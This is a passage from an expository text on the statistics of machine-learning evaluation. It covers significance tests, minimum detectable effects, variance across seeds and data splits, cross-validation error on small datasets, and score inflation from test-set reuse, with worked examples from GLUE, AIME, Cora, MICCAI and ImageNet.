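A still scores 92% and B 90%. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired right-or-wrong results, measures how far the split departs from even. With b photographs that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, it calculates

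χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If two models are equally good, this statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of tests. Here it is (40 − 20)²/60 = 6.7, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. But if the accuracies were unchanged and the models had disagreed on 160 photographs, split 90 to 70, the statistic would be only 2.5. To judge which of two models is better, readers therefore need to know how often the models disagree as well as their published accuracies.

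When the models disagree on only a few examples, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. By luck alone, one model or the other wins five out of five disagreements 6.3% of the time, and six out of six 3.1% of the time. A model therefore has to win at least six disagreements to pass the usual 5% threshold, whatever the size of the test set. On the 42 toothbrush photographs, six photographs make a difference of 14 percentage points.

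Comparing many models makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, compares ten models, which makes 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a 5% significance threshold would produce about two false differences on average. *CLASHarness* therefore divides the threshold by 45. Only 21 of the 45 pairs then differ significantly, and six models can't be distinguished from the leader, Claude Opus 5.

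Small datasets can make a ranking less certain even when they are part of a larger collection. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, ranks 39 models. On question answering, its public datasets could separate 24% of neighbouring pairs in the ranking, but the full collection could separate only 5%. The full collection includes some much smaller internal datasets, and every dataset has equal weight in the overall score, so chance errors from the small datasets carry over into it. To avoid a misleadingly exact order, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) gives the range of ranks each system could occupy if the test examples were redrawn, and it treats the systems at the top of its leaderboard as equals.

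### How small a difference a test can detect

A difference that isn't statistically significant under McNemar's test may still be real, because the test set may be too small to reveal it. Statistical power is the probability that a comparison detects a real difference. Researchers often require a power of at least 80%, and the minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a comparison can detect with that power.

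A rough formula follows from the standard error. If the models disagree on a share d of the examples, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. The true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the measured one to clear that threshold 80% of the time. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about

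2.8 √(d/n).

| Test examples | Models disagree on 5% | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 8.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The first entry is "none" because the formula gives 6.3 points, but two models that disagree on 5% of the examples can differ by at most 5 points.

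*PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, applies the same calculation with a stricter 1% threshold, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.42. Its five best systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average, so the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 points, but the largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points. The benchmark therefore can't rank these five systems, and it doesn't give separate rankings for each language, where there are only about 26 items.

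Low power also tends to exaggerate the differences that people find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of all people prefer system B. A survey of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time. In the survey of 25, at least 18 people (72%) have to choose B for the result to be significant, so every survey of that size that correctly detects the preference exaggerates it. If researchers publish only significant results, the literature will exaggerate it too.

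Card and colleagues applied this reasoning to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that was then the main benchmark for language models. They used 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers and the individual test answers of ten strong models to estimate the size of a typical improvement and how often two models would agree. They then used these estimates to calculate the smallest improvement over the best model of May 2020 that each test could detect.

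| Test | Test examples | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, the average claimed gain was well below what the test could detect. The best model on WNLI already scored 94.5%, with about eight wrong answers, so a gain of 5.26 points would mean correcting nearly all of them. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the improvements already in the literature had come from comparisons with adequate power. The models are long out of date, but the same arithmetic would apply to any new pair of models that agreed as often.

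Rare failures are even harder to compare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight safety test suites to detect a drop in unsafe answers from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranges from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. Putting an upper bound on a single model's failure rate is easier. AdvBench, one of the eight suites, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no unsafe answers to them, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, but the suite has only 22.6% power to detect the drop from 1% to 0.5%.

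### How many claims in medical imaging could be luck

Christodoulou and colleagues examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers backed this up with a significance test. The median gain over the second-best method was 0.01 for both accuracy and Dice.

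For each paper that reported the necessary scores and test set sizes, they estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the winner or better, which they call the probability of a false claim. It can't exceed 50%, because the winner did score higher. Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers reported enough information, so the headline results come from 174 of the 347 papers.

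For classification, the calculation is a Bayesian version of McNemar's comparison. Let p_A and p_B be the reported accuracies of the winner and the runner-up on n test images, and let c be the share of images that both classify correctly. Then the winner alone is correct on n(p_A − c) images, and the runner-up alone on n(p_B − c). The calculation starts with a prior that gives the possible outcomes equal weight, updates it on these counts, and draws many plausible pairs of true success rates. The probability of a false claim is the share of draws in which the runner-up is at least as good as the winner.

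The papers didn't report c, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume it. To choose a value, they ran five network designs on 12 medical tasks and found that two networks were both right on a median of 67% of images, with quartiles of 47% and 83%. For segmentation, they instead used the correlation between two methods' Dice scores across images, taking the median of 0.67 from 19 methods in an earlier competition. They also estimated standard deviations where papers hadn't reported them.

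| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a false-claim probability above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with a false-claim probability above 30% | 58% | 25% |
| Test set needed to support a gain of 0.01 | at least 8 times the median of 500 images | 10 times the median of 62 images |

A probability above 5% doesn't mean that a claim is false. At 6%, the new method is still very probably better. The figures for 30% are more damaging because they describe results that give little evidence about which method is better.

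The assumed agreement between methods is the weakest part of the classification analysis. Two methods with accuracies of 90% and 89% must both be right on at least 79% of the images, so they cannot have the assumed agreement of 67%. In such cases, Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value. For these two methods, that value implies that they never misclassify the same image, which is unrealistic because some images are hard for every model. The assumption exaggerates how often the methods disagree, and therefore the probability of a false claim.

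However, correcting it would change little for a typical paper. With 500 test images, these two methods have a false-claim probability of about 31% if they share no errors and about 25% if they share roughly half. The probability would drop below 5% only if they disagreed on seven or fewer images. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated their analysis with the upper and lower quartiles of agreement and reached the same overall conclusion.

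### Language-model exams with 30 questions

Developers of language models often report scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. A year's two papers have 30 questions in total, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 points. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both got 29 questions right on AIME 2025. The 95% Wilson interval for that score runs from 83% to 99%. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) includes results on an even smaller test, Apex, which has 12 competition problems worth 8.3 points each.

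These scores also vary from one run to the next, because language models generate text partly at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other tests, changing only the random seed, and found differences of up to 15 points on AIME. Even when averaged over several seeds, one model's score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method for language models, warns that a three-point gain on AIME from a single run is usually noise.

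Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models whose developers had claimed improvements. Three were versions of Open-RS, made by further training a small DeepSeek model, with reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, the original model averaged 28.7% and the three versions 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, with no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, also trained from the DeepSeek model, averaged 37.0%. It also led by 8 points on AIME 2025, so its advantage wasn't confined to one set of questions.

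That second exam matters because repeated runs remove only some of the chance error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the part that comes from the model's varying answers from the part that comes from the choice of questions. With n questions and K answers to each,

variance of the score = (question variance + answer variance / K) / n.

Suppose a model averages 50% on 30 questions, and the variance between questions equals the variance between runs on the same question. Going from one run per question to an unlimited number reduces the standard error only from 9.1 to 6.5 points. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore bases its significance tests on the number of problems rather than the number of answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical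 models to separate these sources of variation and to estimate the difficulty of each question.

Averaging helps more in a paired comparison, because models of similar ability tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The differences that remain come mostly from their varying answers. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives the difference in scores needed for significance between two typical models:

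| Comparison | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 |

If the variances were similar on AIME, the last figure would rise to between 5 and 9 points on its 30 questions. Averaging helps less in a worked example by Miller (2024), which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) quotes. There, more answers per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

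When models solve some of the tasks in a very small test and fail others, their results vary as they do on any other test, and the same standard errors apply, even if the tasks are hard. One defence of such tests is that nobody can solve a sufficiently hard problem by guessing. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, since a model that solved an important open problem would need no larger sample. But a benchmark of such problems would produce almost no successes, so it could not show which of two failing models was better.

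## How much do results change with the data split and the training run?

The margins calculated so far apply to one trained network, but most papers make the broader claim that one way of designing and training a network is better than another. If the researchers split the same data differently or trained again, they would get a different network with a different score. On small benchmarks, the score often changes by several points, which is more than the gain a typical paper reports.

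A factory that has already trained its network needs only the margin of error on that network's test score. A factory that plans to retrain the same design for every new part also needs to know how much the results vary between training runs.

### Separating the sources of variation

Results vary with which examples are in the training set and with the seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Results also vary with the settings that developers tune, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The settings developers choose depend partly on luck and partly on their tuning budget, the number of combinations they can try.

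To separate these sources, researchers train many times and change one thing at a time. Suppose a team trains a network on three random splits of its data, with three seeds for each, and gets these accuracies:

| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 84% | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Split B | 77% | 75% | 79% | 77% |
| Split C | 85% | 89% | 87% | 87% |

Only the seed changes within a row, so the variance of 4 within each row comes from the seed. The three row averages have a variance of 25. Seeds account for some of this, because an average of three runs has a seed variance of 4/3, or about 1.3. The splits contribute the remaining 25 − 1.3 = 23.7. A single run on a random split has a total variance of 23.7 + 4 = 27.7, which is a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and the split accounts for 86% of the variance. Three splits are too few for a reliable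 estimate, but the same calculation works for a hundred.

This breakdown shows which repeats are worth paying for. If V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has a variance of

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

Nine runs on one split all share that split's effect on the score, so their results are correlated, with ρ = 23.7/27.7 = 0.86. Their average has a standard error of 4.9 points, only slightly less than the 5.3 points of a single run. Nine runs that each use a new split and a new seed take the same computing time, and their average has a standard error of 1.8 points.

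Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much results varied with the data split and the training run on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and two of the GLUE language tests. They trained 200 times for each source of variation in training, and repeated the whole tuning process 20 times for each of three tuning methods. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. The starting parameters usually caused less than half as much, and tuning caused about as much as the starting parameters.

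Researchers who repeat their runs often change only the starting parameters. Even on the task where this worked best, averaging many such runs was only as precise as averaging two runs with everything redone, including the tuning.

On the three classification tasks, redrawing the data changed the scores about as much as the test set's standard error predicts, so most of that variation came from having too few test examples. With very few training examples, the choice of training set can matter much more, as it does in graph learning.

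### One split of Cora

In 2016, researchers published a split of the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed with 20 training papers for each subject. Many later studies tested new graph networks on the same split. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) checked whether the rankings held on other splits.

The study compared four designs, all of which classify a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN) is one of the earliest and simplest. MoNet learns more flexible filters, and the graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The study tested three versions of GraphSAGE, which summarise the neighbours' features in different ways.

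Earlier papers trained these models under different rules. GCN, for example, stopped after at most 200 passes through the data, while GAT could run for up to 100,000. Shchur and colleagues gave every model the same training procedure and stopping rule, and an equally thorough search for good settings. They used eight graphs: the three citation networks, a larger version of Cora, two networks of co-authors, and two of Amazon products that people buy together. For each graph, they trained every model on 100 random splits, with 20 sets of starting parameters per split.

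They also compared the usual split with a single new one of the same size:

| Model | Cora, usual split | Cora, new split | CiteSeer, usual | CiteSeer, new | PubMed, usual | PubMed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9% | 79.0% | 69.5% | 68.6% | 79.0% | 69.5% |
| GAT | 82.8% | 77.9% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| MoNet | 82.2% | 77.9% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 77.7% | 70.7% |
| GraphSAGE (max-pooling) | 77.4% | 74.5% | 67.0% | 63.1% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

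GAT leads on Cora and CiteSeer with the usual split, but GCN leads on both with the new one. On PubMed, GCN drops from first place with the usual split to joint last with the new one. Repeating the training on the usual split would not have revealed that the rankings depend on the split, because GAT's accuracy on Cora had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points across runs on that split.

Across all 100 splits of PubMed, GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 0.5 and 1.0 on the two splits in the table. Squaring these figures suggests that the split caused roughly nine-tenths of the variance. The results must have varied mostly because of which 60 papers the model trained on, and perhaps which 90 it used for validation, since the test set contained more than 19,000 papers and would give a standard error of only about 0.3 points.

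Shchur and colleagues compared the models overall by expressing each score as a percentage of the best score on the same split, then averaging over all splits and graphs. GCN averaged 99.4%, MoNet 99.0%, the simplest GraphSAGE variant 98.3% and GAT 95.9%. The gap between GCN and MoNet is too small to show that GCN is better, but the more elaborate models had no advantage once all the models got equal tuning.

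GAT's average accuracy on the Amazon photo products was low because 138 of its 2,000 runs collapsed to very low scores. Its median accuracy was close to that of the other graph networks. All the models used settings that Shchur and colleagues had chosen on Cora and CiteSeer, so GAT might have avoided some of these failures with settings chosen for the Amazon graphs.

The usual way of splitting these graphs has also changed. In *Simple GNNs with Low Rank Non-parametric Aggregators*, Vinas and Amini (2023) describe how researchers first added 500 labelled validation papers to the 2016 split, then moved to training on 60% of each graph. Training on 60% of Cora means using about 1,600 papers instead of 140. The latest convention also samples 60% of each class separately. Vinas and Amini found that this last change alone could raise the accuracy of simple linear models by more than chance would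 explain. Some of the apparent progress on these graphs may therefore come from easier splits.

### Do the graph networks use the graph?

Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, retested five networks on nine of the TU collections, where the task is to label whole graphs. They tried 32 to 72 combinations of settings for most models and chose among them without using the test data, which took more than 47,000 training runs. They also built simple baselines that ignore the links. For most of the chemical datasets, the baseline counts the atoms of each type and feeds the counts to a small network.

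| Dataset | Graphs | Baseline without links | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 600 | 65.2% ± 6.4 | 59.6% ± 4.5 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 75.8% ± 3.7 | 73.7% ± 3.5 |
| D&D | 1,178 | 78.4% ± 4.5 | 76.6% ± 4.3 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 69.8% ± 2.2 | 80.0% ± 1.4 |

The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across ten test groups. On the three smaller datasets, the baseline's lead is less than one standard deviation, so it may not be better. But a gain of a point or two by a new network on these datasets doesn't show that the network uses the structure of the graphs. The task may not require that structure, or there may be too few graphs to learn it from. On NCI1, the networks clearly use the structure. One of them fitted nearly all of the training labels, while even a baseline with 10,000 hidden units could fit only about 67%.

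Delarue, Bonald and Viard (2024), in *Graph as a Feature*, argue that papers on classifying nodes also leave strong simple methods out of their comparisons. Older methods typically use either a node's features or its links. In the paper's tests, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into probabilities) that used both outperformed the graph networks overall on a varied collection of graphs.

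Graph-learning researchers criticise small benchmark datasets but still use them. *A Binary Classification Social Network Dataset for Graph Machine Learning* (2025) describes Cora as the most used dataset in the field, but also as fairly small and limited in complexity. In *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (2025), Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues argue that many datasets represent the underlying problems badly and that the focus on accuracy encourages overfitting.

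The thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still used the ready-made splits of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, alongside random splits of other graphs and some much larger datasets. *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs* (2026) no longer tests on two popular graphs of Wikipedia pages, because they contain duplicates that could appear in both the training and test sets. It keeps three graphs of university web pages, which have only 100 to 200 nodes each, so a 20% test set from one of them holds 20 to 40 nodes.

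### Fine-tuning with different seeds

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a specific task. For *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, a total of 2,100 times across four GLUE tasks. Within each task, the runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the last layer, which holds 0.0006% of the parameters. Each of the three smaller tasks had 625 runs, one for every combination of 25 orders and 25 sets of starting values.

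On RTE, with 2,500 training examples, the scores had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, more than twice the standard error from its 277 validation examples. On SST-2, with 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was 0.28 points.

Much of the variation on the small tasks came from failed runs, which did little better than always giving the most common answer. On RTE and another small task, MRPC, the scores fell into two clusters, one for failed runs and one for successful runs, so an average with a standard deviation describes them poorly. Fixing either the starting values or the order of the examples reduced the variance on these two tasks by about a tenth or less, because the outcome depended mostly on the combination of the two.

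The best RTE run reached 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. Some of that gain is luck, because 77.3% is the highest of 625 scores.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found similar instability in RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, using five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.07 points on QQP, a very large dataset, to 18.2 on a version of RTE. Training-set size explained only part of the difference between tasks. Runs with similar scores can also give different answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was 0.24 points, but two runs typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions.

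Results can vary much less with newer models. Developers often fine-tune these models with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. *AQLoRA* (2026) compared two variants of this method on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points over three seeds.

Even small variations can mislead when the claimed effects are also small. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a model whose error fell by 0.014 when its training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 examples. With three new seeds, the error fell by 0.001 twice and rose by 0.005 once, so the apparent benefit of more data was probably luck. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed made results vary about twice as much as the sampling error that researchers usually report.

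Results still vary widely between seeds under harder conditions. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 60 million parameters to write database queries. Over three seeds, its accuracy ranged from 27.6% to 38.6% with the smallest LoRA matrices, and from 69.8% to 71.2% when all the parameters were trained. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Llama-2's performance either held up or collapsed, depending on the seed, when 40% of the training labels were wrong.

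Three runs are too few to measure how much results vary between runs. In a test on a smaller model, *AQLoRA* found that one method's variance appeared to be 71 times the other's after three runs each, but only 1.9 times after four and 1.2 times after six. Three runs with the same seed also varied as much as six with different seeds, because the hardware did not do the calculations in exactly the same way each time.

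More repeats can settle a comparison if the difference is large enough. In one test in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), 10 of 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst of 15 runs that trained all the parameters.

### Cross-validation on a hundred examples

Every photograph that a factory sets aside for testing is one fewer for training. With cross-validation, the factory can use each photograph for both, in different training runs. It divides its data into k groups, or folds, tests on each fold after training on the others, and averages the k scores. Tabernik and colleagues used three folds. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, where each fold is a single example.

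The fold scores are not independent. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their examples, and each test example in one fold is a training example in the other nine. One unusual example can therefore affect all ten scores. Researchers often divide the standard deviation across folds by the square root of the number of folds, as if the scores were independent, which makes the average look more precise than it is.

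Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the real error by simulation. He trained linear classifiers with an accuracy of about 75% on small artificial datasets, and compared their cross-validated scores with their accuracy on 10,000 new examples. The formula based on the spread across folds gave margins that were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. From these simulations and from real brain scans, Varoquaux estimated the range that contains about 90% of the errors:

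| Examples in the dataset | Error in cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 300 | ±6 |
| 1,000 | ±3 |

For a finished model tested on 100 independent examples, the corresponding range would be about ±7 points. Cross-validation gives a wider range because the models also vary with their training data and because brain scans are often related to one another. Varoquaux warns that the errors may be even larger for unstable classifiers, which would include a network that sometimes collapses. Samples of this size are common, with a median of 89 across 642 brain-imaging studies.

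On a small dataset, a better cross-validated score may not indicate a better model. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* describes an experiment on gene data from the tumours of 295 breast cancer patients. Researchers drew 50 patients at random, trained a classifier on their data, estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation, and measured its actual error on the other 245. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimated and actual errors were almost unrelated.

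Single folds are even less reliable. *Estimation of minimal data sets sizes for machine learning predictions* measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUROC of individual folds had a standard deviation of 0.20 with a dataset of 100 people and 0.03 with 3,654.

### What repeated splits can fix

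Researchers working with small datasets often repeat cross-validation on new random splits. *Prediction Errors in Learning Drug Response from Gene Expression Data* did this ten times, because results from fewer than 100 samples depend heavily on how the samples are split. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) also recommends repeated random splits over leave-one-out, which gave unstable and biased estimates.

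Repeated splits also help researchers compare two methods. Bouthillier and colleagues propose counting how often method A beats method B when both train and test on the same random splits. They call A better if chance is unlikely to explain its wins and its true win rate could plausibly be 75% or more. In simulations based on their five tasks, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements and reported a false one about 10% of the time. With 50 splits, their criterion missed about 30% and reported a false one about 5% of the time.

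Averaging over many splits makes small datasets more useful, because the result no longer depends on one lucky split. But every split draws on the same examples. As the number of splits grows, the average approaches the model's typical score across splits of that dataset, which may differ from its score on new data. If a researcher treats the splits as independent experiments, enough of them will make almost any difference between two methods statistically significant, even one that occurs only in the examples collected.

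If the cracks in KolektorSDD are easier to find than most, scores will be too high on average no matter how many times the dataset is split. In Varoquaux's simulations, 50 random splits gave slightly smaller errors than leave-one-out but did not solve the problem. Varoquaux considers testing on several datasets the only sound way to compare methods on samples this small.

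## Does repeated use of a small test set inflate scores?

Repeated use of a small test set inflates scores if researchers use those scores to choose which model to report. Scores vary by luck, so if a team tries many versions of a model and publishes the highest score, that score is partly due to luck, even if no version trained on the test examples. With ordinary tuning, the inflation is about one to three points on a test of 500 examples and about a tenth of a point on one of 11,000.

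### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a team tests 100 models on the same 200 photographs, and that each model has a true accuracy of 90% and makes its mistakes independently of the others. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is 5.3 points here. Scores this close to 100% have slightly less room to rise than to fall, so the exact figure is 4.9 points. If the team reported its highest score, it would on average report an accuracy of about 95% for a model that is right 90% of the time.

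On 10,000 photographs, the standard error is 0.3 points, and the best score is only 0.7 points too high. The same calculation for other numbers of models gives:

| Models tried | Inflation on 200 examples | On 1,000 | On 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

Choosing the best of several real models inflates the score less than this, because real models tend to make the same mistakes. They are tested on the same photographs, so an easy set doesn't favour one model over another. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of programs that choose and tune models automatically, therefore warns that estimating the inflation from the standard error of a single model's score gives too high a figure.

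Picking the best of many scores on the same test set inflates the result less when the models make similar mistakes. If, for any two equally good models, one is right and the other wrong on a share d of the n test examples, the models' scores spread by chance with a standard deviation of about √(d/2n). For independent models with 90% accuracy, d is 18%. If d is only 5%, the best of 100 scores on 200 photographs is on average less than 3 percentage points too high. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

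Differences in accuracy between models also reduce the inflation. A model that is far more accurate than the others will score highest without luck, so its score is close to its true accuracy.

### What tuning on the test set adds

Developers often choose a model's settings using the same data they report results on. GLUE's official test labels are secret, for example, so RoBERTa's developers picked the best version on the validation data and reported its score on the same data.

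Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing a model by its test score inflates that score. They tested eight network designs on each of five benchmarks. For each combination, they drew 30 random splits of the data and trained 30 models with different settings on each split, or 36,000 models in total. They then chose one model by its validation score and another by its test score, and compared the two on the test set. The validation and test sets were the same size, so neither method should pick better models on average, and the difference between the two scores measures the inflation.

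| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation, lowest and highest of eight designs |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | about 509 | 1.3 to 2.8 points |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| MRPC | about 750 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Picking the top scorer among 30 equally good, independent models with 70% accuracy would inflate the score on 509 examples by about 4 points. The measured inflation on RTE is lower, as expected when models share mistakes and differ in quality. The extra points disappeared on new data. On 2,000 new images in the style of CIFAR-10, the models chosen by test score averaged 86.12%, and those chosen by validation score averaged 86.16%.

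When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every design on the test set, the designs' ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks. On the other two, one pair of adjacent designs with nearly equal scores swapped places. But when only one design was tuned on the test set, it often overtook a better one. This happened for 18 of the 40 designs. Tuning on the test set therefore does the most harm when only some researchers do it.

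Using the test data to decide when to stop training can inflate a score in the same way. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that this raised AUROC by an average of 0.008 across 2,047 datasets. Papers on defect detection make a similar selection when they report the best test score from any pass through the training data.

### How often people can safely reuse a test set

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error in one model's score, extends easily to many models. If a team fixes k models before anyone sees their test scores, the probability that at least one score is wrong by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

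P(any score is off by ε or more) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores therefore lie within √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n) of the true accuracies. On 200 examples, the 95% margin grows from 9.6 points for one model to 14.4 for a hundred. On 10,000 examples, it grows from 1.4 to 2.0. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of k, it grows slowly, and a large test set can be reused many times. Mania and colleagues calculated that if 257,397 models were each 75.6% accurate, the 50,000 ImageNet images normally used for testing could measure all their accuracies to within one point, with 95% probability.

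This guarantee fails when developers use earlier scores to design later models. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly it can fail. Suppose a competition has hidden yes-or-no labels, and a contestant submits random answers many times. About half of the submissions score above 50% by luck. The contestant combines those by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages over chance. The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), much faster than the √(log k / n) for fixed models.

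Random submissions, and votes based on them, have a true accuracy of 50%. On 200 labels, however, the best of 100 random submissions would score about 59%, a vote based on the same 100 would score about 65%, and a vote based on 1,000 would score about 90%.

Blum and Hardt propose a rule for leaderboards, the Ladder, that limits what contestants can learn from their scores. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the best score so far by more than a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. Contestants would then learn nothing new from most random submissions.

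The proof relies on the fact that the announced score can change only rarely. If the margin is 0.05, a score between 0 and 1 can improve at most about 20 times. This limits the number of possible sequences of announcements, and therefore the number of models that a contestant could build in response to them. The bound for fixed models then applies to all of these models at once. With a suitable margin, the error in the announced best score is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the contestant uses.

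They also applied a version of the rule to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. They suggest that researchers who build only on clear improvements are following the rule without knowing it, which may explain why test sets often stay reliable for longer than worst-case estimates imply.

However, the Ladder offers little protection for small tests. With 1,000 submissions and 200 examples, (log k / n)^(1/3) is 33 percentage points, before multiplying by any constants. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes how a weakness in the Ladder allows severe overfitting when the sample is small. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) adds that when a benchmark reports several criteria instead of one score, the number of examples needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number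 of criteria.

### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years. If this repeated use had inflated the scores, models should do worse on new images, and the newest models, whose designs had drawn on the most earlier test results, should have gained the least real accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by collecting 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

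Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the rankings barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the results closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points.

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one. For ImageNet, the gain was 1.11 points. If the later models had mainly adapted to the old test images, their gains would have been smaller on the new ones.

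The new images were probably harder than the original ones. Recht and colleagues had online workers judge whether each candidate image matched its label, then assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool. Models scored an average of 11.8 points lower than on the original test when given the version meant to match it, and 2.1 points higher than on the original when given the version with the images that workers had accepted most often.

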